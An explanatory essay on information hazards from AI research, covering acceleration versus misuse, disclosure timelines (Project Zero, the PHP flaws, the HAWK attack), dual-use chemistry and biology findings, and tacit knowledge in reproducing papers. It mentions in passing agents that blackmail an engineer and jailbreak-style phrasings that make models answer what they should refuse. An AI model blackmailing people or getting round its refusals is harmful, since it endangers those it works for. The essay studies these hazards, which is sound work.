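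The argument applies to an AI company if its methods leak quickly. The company then trains more cheaply than its rivals for only a short time, until everybody can train cheaply. But Bostrom's leader can slow down because nobody is close behind, and few AI companies have such a lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that several leading laboratories were probably only months apart.

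### Different readers, different precautions

| | Misuse hazard | Acceleration hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to read the finding for harm to follow | A few people who want to do harm | Competent laboratories, most of which mean well |
| What the harm is | A crime or attack with identifiable victims | Stronger models sooner, with less time to make them safe |
| Whether anyone can build a defence | Often: repair the flaw, detect the attack or warn the targets | Only indirectly, through faster safety work or an agreement to slow down |
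| Whether trusted recipients reduce the risk | Yes, if they keep the secret | Only if they also refrain from using it |

Unlike misuse, acceleration does not require a reader with bad intentions. A bank's security staff can read about an attack without robbing anyone, but a careful laboratory that reads how to halve the cost of training will probably use the method for its next model. There are also fairly many potential readers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers work on matters relevant to the most capable models.

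Conjecture therefore tries to keep such findings from everyone, including people who could not use them, because each person who knows a secret may pass it on. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. (This assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.)

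A rule designed to catch findings that accelerate AI development can miss findings that people could misuse. Conjecture's rule covers code, techniques and theories that help train networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique someone else has already published. The half-price method falls under the rule. Instructions for turning an ordinary chatbot into a patient, persuasive scammer do not, because they don't make training faster. Conjecture acknowledged this limit and told staff that they would have to extend the policy explicitly to hide other kinds of information.

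A rule designed to prevent misuse can miss findings that accelerate AI research. A reviewer who asks "Who could hurt someone with this, and how?" will find no obvious attacker or victim for the half-price method. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights, which a spammer could have used, but published the technical paper, which was more useful to laboratories that wanted to build something bigger. A reviewer worried about acceleration might have released the weights before the paper.

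Some findings need to be checked for both misuse and acceleration. For example, a method that lets AI agents work unattended for days would speed up a laboratory's research and also help criminals hack computer systems.

### The case that acceleration is harmful

The argument has three premises:

1. Findings make AI systems more capable sooner.
2. Safety work does not speed up by the same amount.
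3. Having less time before very capable systems arrive makes a disaster more likely.

If all three are true, a finding can do harm even though every reader is honest.

There is good evidence that findings matter in general. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Some algorithmic progress comes from methods that companies never publish, so the overall progress does not show how much publication contributes.

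A publication policy can delay progress more than withholding a single paper would, because it covers all of a laboratory's papers. One paper changes little, since progress also depends on chips, money and trained engineers. If 200 equally useful papers produced a year's progress, withholding one would delay the field by less than two days. A laboratory that wrote 20 of the 200 could hold back about five weeks of progress a year, provided that nobody else made the same discoveries. But papers are not equally useful. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gained, so withholding only the rare important papers would achieve nearly as much as withholding every paper.

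Safety researchers object to the second premise because they need capable models to study. Nobody could have learned from GPT-2 how a modern agent behaves when it has a chance to blackmail an engineer. Capable models can also do some of the safety research themselves. But faster progress leaves less time to study each model. If a new generation arrives every six months instead of every 12, researchers see each one sooner but have half as long to study it before the next replaces it. They get more done on each generation only if the better models make them more than twice as fast.

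Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, evidently doubts that safety work will keep pace on its own. According to Kaplan, he has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

The third premise is the hardest to assess, because speeding up now can slow progress later. If few people work on some improvement, easy gains accumulate, and a rush of investment may eventually collect them at once. Collecting them early makes the later rush smaller. Time close to the arrival of dangerous systems may also be more useful than time now, since researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will find the danger easier to see.

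Suppose speeding AI up by ten days today slows it by four days later. If each of those later days is worth three of today's, the world loses ten days and gains the equivalent of twelve. If each is worth only two, the world gains the equivalent of eight and is worse off. Nobody has measured how large the later slowdown would be or how much more those days would be worth, so this objection makes it uncertain whether acceleration is harmful but does not show that it is safe. Some preparations, such as passing laws and training researchers, also take years, and a few extra days at the end would not make up for starting them late.

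### Secrecy that is also good for business

Another reason for outsiders to be suspicious of the argument is that it recommends what companies would want to do anyway. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Three years later, it let the evaluation organisation METR examine how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

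That explanation is equally consistent with a company protecting the public or protecting its lead. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are but cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

Withholding a finding to avoid accelerating AI research can be justified even if it also protects a company's lead. One way to tell the two motives apart is to look at how the company uses the findings it keeps. A company that cares only about its lead will use them as fast as it can, while one that fears acceleration has a reason to hold back. AP (2026) reported that, according to METR's analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's secrecy may have slowed its rivals, but the company was still advancing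 the frontier itself.

### The case for sharing what models can do

The acceleration argument is much weaker for capability findings than for training techniques. The engineers pushing hardest for progress already work with the models every day, so a published test result may teach a leading laboratory very little. It may teach a minister much more, and governments tend to respond to what AI systems can visibly do. Withholding capability findings can also do harm, because a company that underestimates its own model may spend too little on guarding the weights, or trust a safety test because it wrongly assumes that the model cannot recognise one.

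This case for openness does not cover everything an evaluator might publish. Evaluators often have to build a good AI agent to find out what one can do, and their prompts and software may help others build a better one. They can publish the results without the design, but then outsiders cannot easily check how hard the evaluators tried to build a capable agent.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published an unusual capability finding: how their models' pretraining loss had changed over time. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training in reasoning and good behaviour, so lower is better. Rivals can see from the curves how fast each company is moving, which is a signaling hazard, but they cannot learn from them how to keep up. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve because he wants laboratories to develop shared measures for pacing AI, although he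 sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. If such limits work, publishing a capability finding will have helped to slow AI down.

### How much progress one technique is worth

To judge how much a technique accelerates the field, it helps to know how fast the field is moving anyway. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They assumed that

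C = k · ln F + b,

where F is the compute used in training, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

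If a technique divides the compute needed by g, and the field divides it by r every year, the technique is worth ln g / ln r years of progress. For the half-price method, that is

ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years,

or about 4.6 months.

Suppose the counterfactual delay is three months, because others would find the method by then. If the team publishes today, other developers spend the next three months 4.6 months ahead of where they would have been, and after that publication makes no difference. If nobody else would have found the method for ten years, the same paper would keep other developers ahead for a decade.

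The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. Their central estimate was ninefold when they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

Other studies found slower progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is also about 44-fold, over six years.

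| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Value of the half-price method |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Patel and Han, small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3.8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50-fold | 2.1 months |

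Algorithmic efficiency may now be rising faster than Ho and colleagues measured in 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times faster. But if efficiency is rising faster, the half-price method is worth less time than the table suggests.

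The calculation also assumes that the method halves costs at every scale, but many techniques help more in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a much larger one. At the sixfold rate, the technique would be worth 19 days of progress at the small scale and about nine months at the large one.

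Two further assumptions are that developers can use the method as soon as they read about it, and that its gain adds to those of other techniques instead of overlapping with them. The claim that there is no lasting difference also requires that nobody builds on the method during the three months. If someone does, later discoveries may also come sooner, but by at most three months, because everyone would have had the method three months later anyway.

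### How soon someone else would find it

In practice, the counterfactual delay is a guess, because nobody can observe the same finding both published and withheld. Simultaneous discoveries provide some evidence, and a striking one in October 2026 concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time needed to tell whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true grows exponentially with the number of its true-or-false variables.

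OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis, which had stood for more than 20 years. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and describes the two results as independent. If OpenAI had withheld its proof, Anthropic would already have had one. Withholding it would probably have delayed publication of a refutation by days or weeks, depending on how long Anthropic would have taken to publish without a competitor's announcement.

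The problem's long history was therefore a poor guide to how soon the next discoverer would solve it. Both companies had very strong models at the same time and could aim them at the same famous question. An accidental discovery in an obscure area of AI training may not be matched by a second, independent one. The evidence is also biased, because people hear about a double discovery when both parties publish, but they don't hear about a finding that one party keeps secret and nobody else makes.

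A longer delay would not have prevented misuse in this case, because the refutation has no criminal use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

A competitor can be slow to benefit from an idea even after it is public. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic got working later. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit, even though OpenAI had announced the general approach in September 2024 and DeepSeek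 had described its own version in detail the following January. Others attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents that help its engineers write code, and the public scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The same delay can also help much more against misuse than against acceleration. If a software company needs two months to fix a flaw, keeping an attack secret for three months may prevent the harm entirely. Keeping the half-price method secret for three months gives safety researchers at most three more months, and only if the team does not use it to build a stronger model in the meantime.

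## Attack methods and findings about dangerous capabilities

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online shop ships orders without checking that the customer has paid. The shop's programmers need that detail to fix the flaw, but a thief needs only the same detail to exploit it. The team with the half-price training method could leave out its measurements, whereas this researcher has nothing comparable to leave out.

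Bostrom's categories fit findings about attack methods badly. An exact account of a flaw is a data hazard and a vague one is an idea hazard, but a vague account gives programmers little help in fixing the flaw. Bostrom's classification by effect correctly puts the finding among the adversarial risks but doesn't tell the researcher what to do. The harm depends mostly on whether defenders can act before attackers do, which depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly people install it. Neither of Bostrom's classifications covers these factors.

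A weakness in an AI model is hardest to deal with if people have already downloaded the weights, because the developer cannot recall their copies. By contrast, software maintainers can usually repair a flaw and send users a new version, and designers can withdraw something that nobody uses yet.

### Telling the maintainer first

People who find software flaws usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They privately tell whoever maintains the software, wait while the maintainer prepares a fix, and then publish. The wait gives the maintainer a head start on attackers, and the promise to publish gives the maintainer a reason to hurry. Publication also shows users why they need to update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

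Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that this wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Waiting has become riskier because AI makes it more likely that attackers will find the same flaw themselves.

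As a hypothetical example, if attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of finding a flaw, their chance of finding it during a 90-day wait is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, their chance of finding it is about 60% during a 90-day wait and 26% during a 30-day wait.

Project Zero also used to wait up to 30 extra days before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users could install the fix. Silvanovich dropped this because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw almost immediately by studying the fix. The new policy applies regardless of a flaw's severity, since attackers are at least as likely to find a mild flaw as a severe one.

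The wait is falling gradually because software companies objected to a sudden cut. They could not yet repair flaws that fast, so a sudden cut would have left users exposed. Companies might also have rushed to fix whatever Project Zero had reported, leaving more serious flaws unfixed in the meantime. Project Zero can still make exceptions when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five exceptions in 12 years.

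Coordinated disclosure works best for repairable software because the flaw can be reported to someone who can fix it, and knowledge of the flaw is much less useful to attackers once users have installed the fix. It still requires everyone who knows about the flaw to keep it secret until then.

### How the PHP disclosure broke down

By some estimates, about 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

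According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The work stalled repeatedly because nobody had found a practical attack, and there was no publication deadline to force a decision.

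In July 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted AI models. Calif reported an attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. From then on, fixing it was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff. Another security firm, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare, partly to prepare defences before anyone announced the flaws.

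Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was exemplary in some ways until it broke down at the end. The maintainers had planned to publish on 22 October, but information began to leak two days earlier.

| Time (UTC) | What became public | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers of the two flaws | Attention: people learned that PHP was worth examining |
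| Later that day | PHP's notice that it would release the fixes a day early | Attention: it confirmed that the matter was urgent |
| Half an hour after the notice | A video of a working attack, which Calif posted by mistake | Idea: it proved that an attack was possible and gave away some details |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Software containing the fix, from the company Chainguard | Data: attackers could study the exact repair |
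| 21 October, 14:00 (scheduled) | The official fixes and technical details | Data, but users could now protect themselves |

Chainguard's experience suggests that even the catalogue numbers could do harm. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said a researcher had mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, and that his team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris (2026) concludes in *PHP2Shell* that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Anyone can read PHP's source code, so the team learned only where to look from the hint. This is an attention hazard, and AI makes it worse by doing most of the searching.

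Project Zero gives a similar hint each time it reports a flaw, by announcing the product and the date soon afterward. The hint is probably weak, because the team now finds several flaws a week in some products, and attackers already know those products are worth examining.

Chainguard had received the fix in advance, on the understanding that it would wait for the official release. Lorenc said he released it early because attacks had begun. The Foundation replied that it had found no working attack code in public and accused Chainguard of breaking the agreement (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, three days before the leak, according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

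Amazon's discovery suggests that at least one attacker already knew about the flaw, which supports Lorenc's fear. Whether he was right to act on it is still unclear. His customers could protect themselves about six hours sooner, but during those hours everyone else who used PHP had no fix, and attackers could study the early fix.

Moussouris points out that each new finder of a flaw raises the odds of a leak. People who never agreed to an embargo can also break it by accident. One forum user did so without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Moussouris compares the case with a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky disclosed in 2008. The software makers disguised the purpose of their fix, and a company accidentally published the details 13 days after users could install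 it. In the 2026 case, the leak came before the fix, and disguising the fix's purpose might not have kept the flaw secret for even a day.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Attackers exploited the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a large wave of attacks in late October. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The evidence doesn't show whether it did, because there may have been few attacks only because so many people closed their sites or updated quickly.

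Even in this case, the fix did not reach everyone. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, ran versions too old to receive the fix. Their owners would have to move to a newer version or find another defence.

### HAWK, a design withdrawn before anyone used it

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today.

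HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, the secret numbers that protect signatures. For a small version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then have lost many of its advantages.

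Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and coordinated an announcement on the public mailing list of NIST, the US agency that runs the competition. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). NIST still listed it as a candidate on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026), but an official list may take time to be updated. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) argues that the withdrawal shows the evaluation process working as intended.

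The demonstration code is a data hazard, and the principle behind the attack is an idea hazard. Neither could do much damage because no product relied on HAWK, so Anthropic had little reason to hold back the details. The weeks between June and the announcement gave the designers time to help verify the result, but weren't needed to protect users.

The announcement was more hazardous as a capability finding. It created an idea hazard by showing that someone with $100,000 and access to a strong model could find a mathematical weakness that experts had missed. Anthropic also wrote that many ciphers protecting modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve. That sentence could direct cryptographers to the systems that most need checking, but it is also an attention hazard, like the hint about PHP.

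Anthropic raises but does not answer the question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a cryptographic system that people rely on. Coordinated disclosure would be the natural starting point, but a deadline of 30 or even 90 days might be far too short if companies had to replace the system in many devices. Project Zero faced a similar difficulty with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and made an exception to its deadline.

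### When the user does not want the fix

A weakness in an AI model might be a way of phrasing requests that makes it answer questions it should refuse. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the change. Coordinated disclosure then works much as it does for ordinary software. The repair may be less complete, though, because the weakness comes from what the model learned rather than from one faulty line of code, and blocking one phrasing can leave many similar ones that still work.

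A 90-day wait does not work for models that people run on their own machines. A website's owner wants the PHP fix because the attack would hurt the website, but someone who uses a downloaded model to write scams benefits from its weakness and will keep the old copy. The developer can use the wait to repair its next model, but not the copies already in circulation.

Someone who finds a way to misuse a model may do more good by telling the people who can protect the victims than by telling the developer. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a released model imitate a bank's messages convincingly. The developer cannot stop it, but banks can change how they contact customers. The researcher could then publish how often the method works and how convincing the messages are, without the exact wording. Leaving out the wording would make it harder for other researchers to check the result or test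 whether newer models have the same weakness.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

A capability finding about chemistry or biology raises the same problem as an attack method, but there may be no maintainer to notify. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe facing this problem in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Some of them worked at a small company that used AI to propose new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to discuss at a conference how others might misuse such technology, a question the company's researchers had hardly considered.

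As an experiment, the researchers set their model to look for harmful molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons, which suggests that the model's predictions were not arbitrary. But the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted. The researchers did not make any of them or investigate whether anyone could, and designing a molecule on a computer is much easier than producing it and using it as a weapon.

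Urbina and colleagues published the general approach, the number of molecules and the time taken, but not the list of molecules. The list would have been a data hazard, since a chemist could have searched it for something easy to make. They published the rest so that other drug designers would recognise a danger that Urbina's team had overlooked.

The idea hazard remained after the list was withheld. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. A reader with a similar model could produce another list in an afternoon, so the omission mainly protected against people who lacked such a model or the skill to use one. No software update could solve this problem, and the paper suggested slower remedies, including ethics training for scientists and offering models through an online service that can restrict who uses them.

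### Proteins that slipped past screening

Wittmann and colleagues (2025) had a better opportunity to arrange a fix. Their *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, concerns companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles the genetic code for something dangerous, such as a toxin. AI tools can design proteins that look different from a known toxin but may work similarly, so the software might miss them.

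The team used such tools to design variants of dangerous proteins on a computer, then ran their DNA sequences through several screening programs, which missed many of them. The team did not make the proteins, so it could only estimate which variants would work.

Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with DNA companies and the makers of the screening programs to improve them. The improved versions caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work, but still missed about 3%.

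The paper reports the weakness, the general method and the results after the repair. The team placed the sensitive data and some of the code under the control of IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which checks who is asking and why before it grants access. This lets other scientists test the findings without the sequences being public. The sequences would be a data hazard if published, because they could show an attacker which orders the old programs had missed. The published weakness remains an idea hazard, and companies that have not updated their software are still vulnerable.

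Controlled access was practical for Wittmann and colleagues because screening depends on a fairly small number of software makers and DNA companies. By warning them, the researchers could reduce the harm from their finding before publishing it, which probably mattered more than which details they left out of the paper. Urbina and colleagues had no comparable group to warn, since many chemists can obtain a program that proposes molecules.

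### Gaps in the public evidence

Withholding details also makes it harder for the public to judge how serious a danger is. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that concerns about information hazards leave gaps in the public evidence on biological and chemical risks. Developers and governments may have run relevant tests without publishing the full results.

The most useful tests measure uplift, or how much a resource improves a person's ability to do a task compared with what they already had. Suppose a company reports that 10% of novices completed a laboratory task with a search engine and 15% with its AI model. The difference may mean little if the task was routine, but it is alarming if the task was the hardest step in making a weapon. Readers need a description of the task to interpret the result, but the company may reasonably refuse to give one, because it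 would show which step is hardest and how to complete it.

Because of the gap, a sceptic may conclude from the thin public record that there is little to fear, while someone else may assume that the secret results are terrible. Outsiders also cannot point out weaknesses in the tests, such as questions that were too easy or poor instructions to the model.

Independent experts can examine the full results in private, as users of IBBIS's data can, and publish their judgement. This helps if readers trust the experts and know what the experts were allowed to see. It works less well when the experts disagree, because the public cannot inspect the evidence they disagree about.

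### What authors report doing

A survey examined 54 papers on offensive language-model agents, which are AI systems that look for and exploit weaknesses in computers. It found that 57% of the papers (about 31) recognised that the work was dual use, and 15% (about eight) reported countermeasures.

The difference suggests that authors are much more willing to mention the problem than to describe doing anything about it. Countermeasures such as withholding code or warning a software maker take more effort than writing a sentence that acknowledges dual use, and they may make the paper less useful to others.

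These figures reflect what authors reported, which may differ from what they did. Some may have privately warned a company without mentioning it in their paper, and others may have had no reason to act because their agent was too weak to help a real attacker. The survey also covers only one field, and the shares could be quite different among biologists, who have debated these questions for longer. Because it counts only published papers, it leaves out researchers who took the strongest precaution by not publishing.

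## Tacit knowledge and how much a published paper gives away

A paper can be hard to use even if its authors didn't deliberately withhold anything, because written accounts leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing. If readers need a lot of this knowledge to use a paper, then papers are less hazardous than they look. The idea that readers need it comes from studies of physicists, and AI agents now give some reason to doubt it.

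### Lasers and bombs

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Collins found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. People learned from visits, phone calls and colleagues who moved between laboratories.

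Collins later gave an example in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today). The wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (which resists sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

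Advice from a successful laboratory could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British group found such machining impossible, but an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others admitted that they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer anything else. Ordinary secrecy like this fails once somebody talks. But even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them, so they could not have written everything down if they had wanted to.

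Mackenzie and Spinardi made a similar case about nuclear weapons in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would test the following month. Soviet designers set out to copy it but needed four years, a little more time than the Americans had spent on the first one. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

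Lack of know-how explains only part of this delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. But although the information Fuchs passed on was about as complete as a data hazard could be, the designers who received it still had to develop many of the engineering skills themselves.

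Applied to AI, the argument is that building what a paper describes takes skill that the paper alone does not provide and that few people have. This is most reassuring about misuse by amateurs and much less so about acceleration, because the laboratories that could speed up AI progress already employ people with that skill.

### What machine learning papers leave out

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applies Collins's classification of tacit knowledge to AI research. Authors leave out some details because they assume readers know earlier work, and a reader can usually recover these from the cited papers' code. Other details come from experience, and a reader finds them by running a program and seeing what goes wrong. The habits of a whole field are the hardest to recover, and they become visible only when someone compares many projects.

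Researchers often clean data by habit. Li and colleagues give the example of standard preparation steps, which researchers may not think to mention because everyone they know does the same. Researchers also tend to learn from experience how to fix instability, where the calculations break down during training. In 2022, Meta published its logbook from training the OPT language model, a rare written record of such knowledge.

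Authors tend to leave out failed runs, though DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked for R1. Papers may also omit basic facts about infrastructure. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know how much compute it would take to reproduce a result from each of 100 recent papers. They could take the figure directly from only 20 of them and had to estimate the rest.

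Judgment about which ideas will still work at a larger scale may be the most valuable thing a published paper leaves out. An experienced researcher may have this judgment, but readers don't acquire it from a table of small-scale results.

Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge formally. Reproducing a paper requires many decisions, such as how to prepare the data. Let R₀ be the paper alone, and let R₃ be the paper together with related code, the results of the reader's own attempts, and code and results from the wider field. Write R ⊢ φ if reader A can correctly settle decision φ using R. The tacit knowledge in the paper is then

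K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}.

The set K depends on the reader. A decision may be tacit for a student but obvious to an expert, and it stops being tacit for anyone who learns to work it out from the text. The definition excludes anything that even R₃ would not reveal. By contrast, Mackenzie and Spinardi's definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Papers will stay safe for a long time if much of the missing know-how cannot be put into words, but readers may recover it by experiment if people have merely not written it down.

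Experiments are much faster in software than in a laser laboratory, because an AI researcher can change a setting and rerun the program in minutes, without machining a new electrode. Li and colleagues built an AI agent that recovers details missing from papers by running such experiments and studying related code. On 40 recent papers, its programs' performance differed from that of the official versions by about 10% on average.

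### Rebuilding papers by hand

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported trying to implement 255 papers, dated from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 of them, or 64%.

Machine learning papers gave away much more than the laser papers did. Raff reproduced 139 of 205 papers, or about two-thirds, without contacting their authors. He sent the authors questions about another 50, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply but only 1 of the 24 for which he did not.

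The difference between 22 of 26 and 1 of 24 is large, but the replies may not explain all of it. Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Still, the result closely resembles the laser builders' experience, since a short conversation could apparently supply what the text lacked.

Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. He suspected that such papers might leave out details of how the machines were connected and how the work was scheduled. He also worked alone and on subjects that interested him, so someone else might have had more success with different papers. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off.

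The outside replications of GPT-2 in 2019 showed that missing details did not stop determined groups for long. Within six months, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had succeeded, even though Howard had estimated that a copy would cost $50,000 to $100,000. OpenAI's count does not show how closely each copy matched the original, and groups that failed had less reason to come forward.

### Rebuilding papers with AI agents

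In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference and asked them to rebuild the experiments from scratch. The agents could search the web but could not look at the original code. They also received clarifications from each paper's authors, which made the test fairer but supplied some of the know-how that an ordinary reader would lack.

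Each agent had to submit a program that would reproduce the paper's results. The team ran the program on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in. A language model then graded the submission against requirements that the team had written with the papers' authors. The 20 papers had 8,316 requirements in total, each graded pass or fail. Some concerned whether the code was correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its results matched the paper's.

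The team arranged the requirements as a tree, with broad goals at the top and specific ones at the bottom. The score for a broad goal is the weighted average of the scores below it,

s = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

and the score at the top is the agent's score for the paper. Suppose, with invented weights, that writing the code for an experiment counts for 1, running it for 1 and matching the result for 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result scores 50%. A middling score can therefore mean that the agent reproduced nothing.

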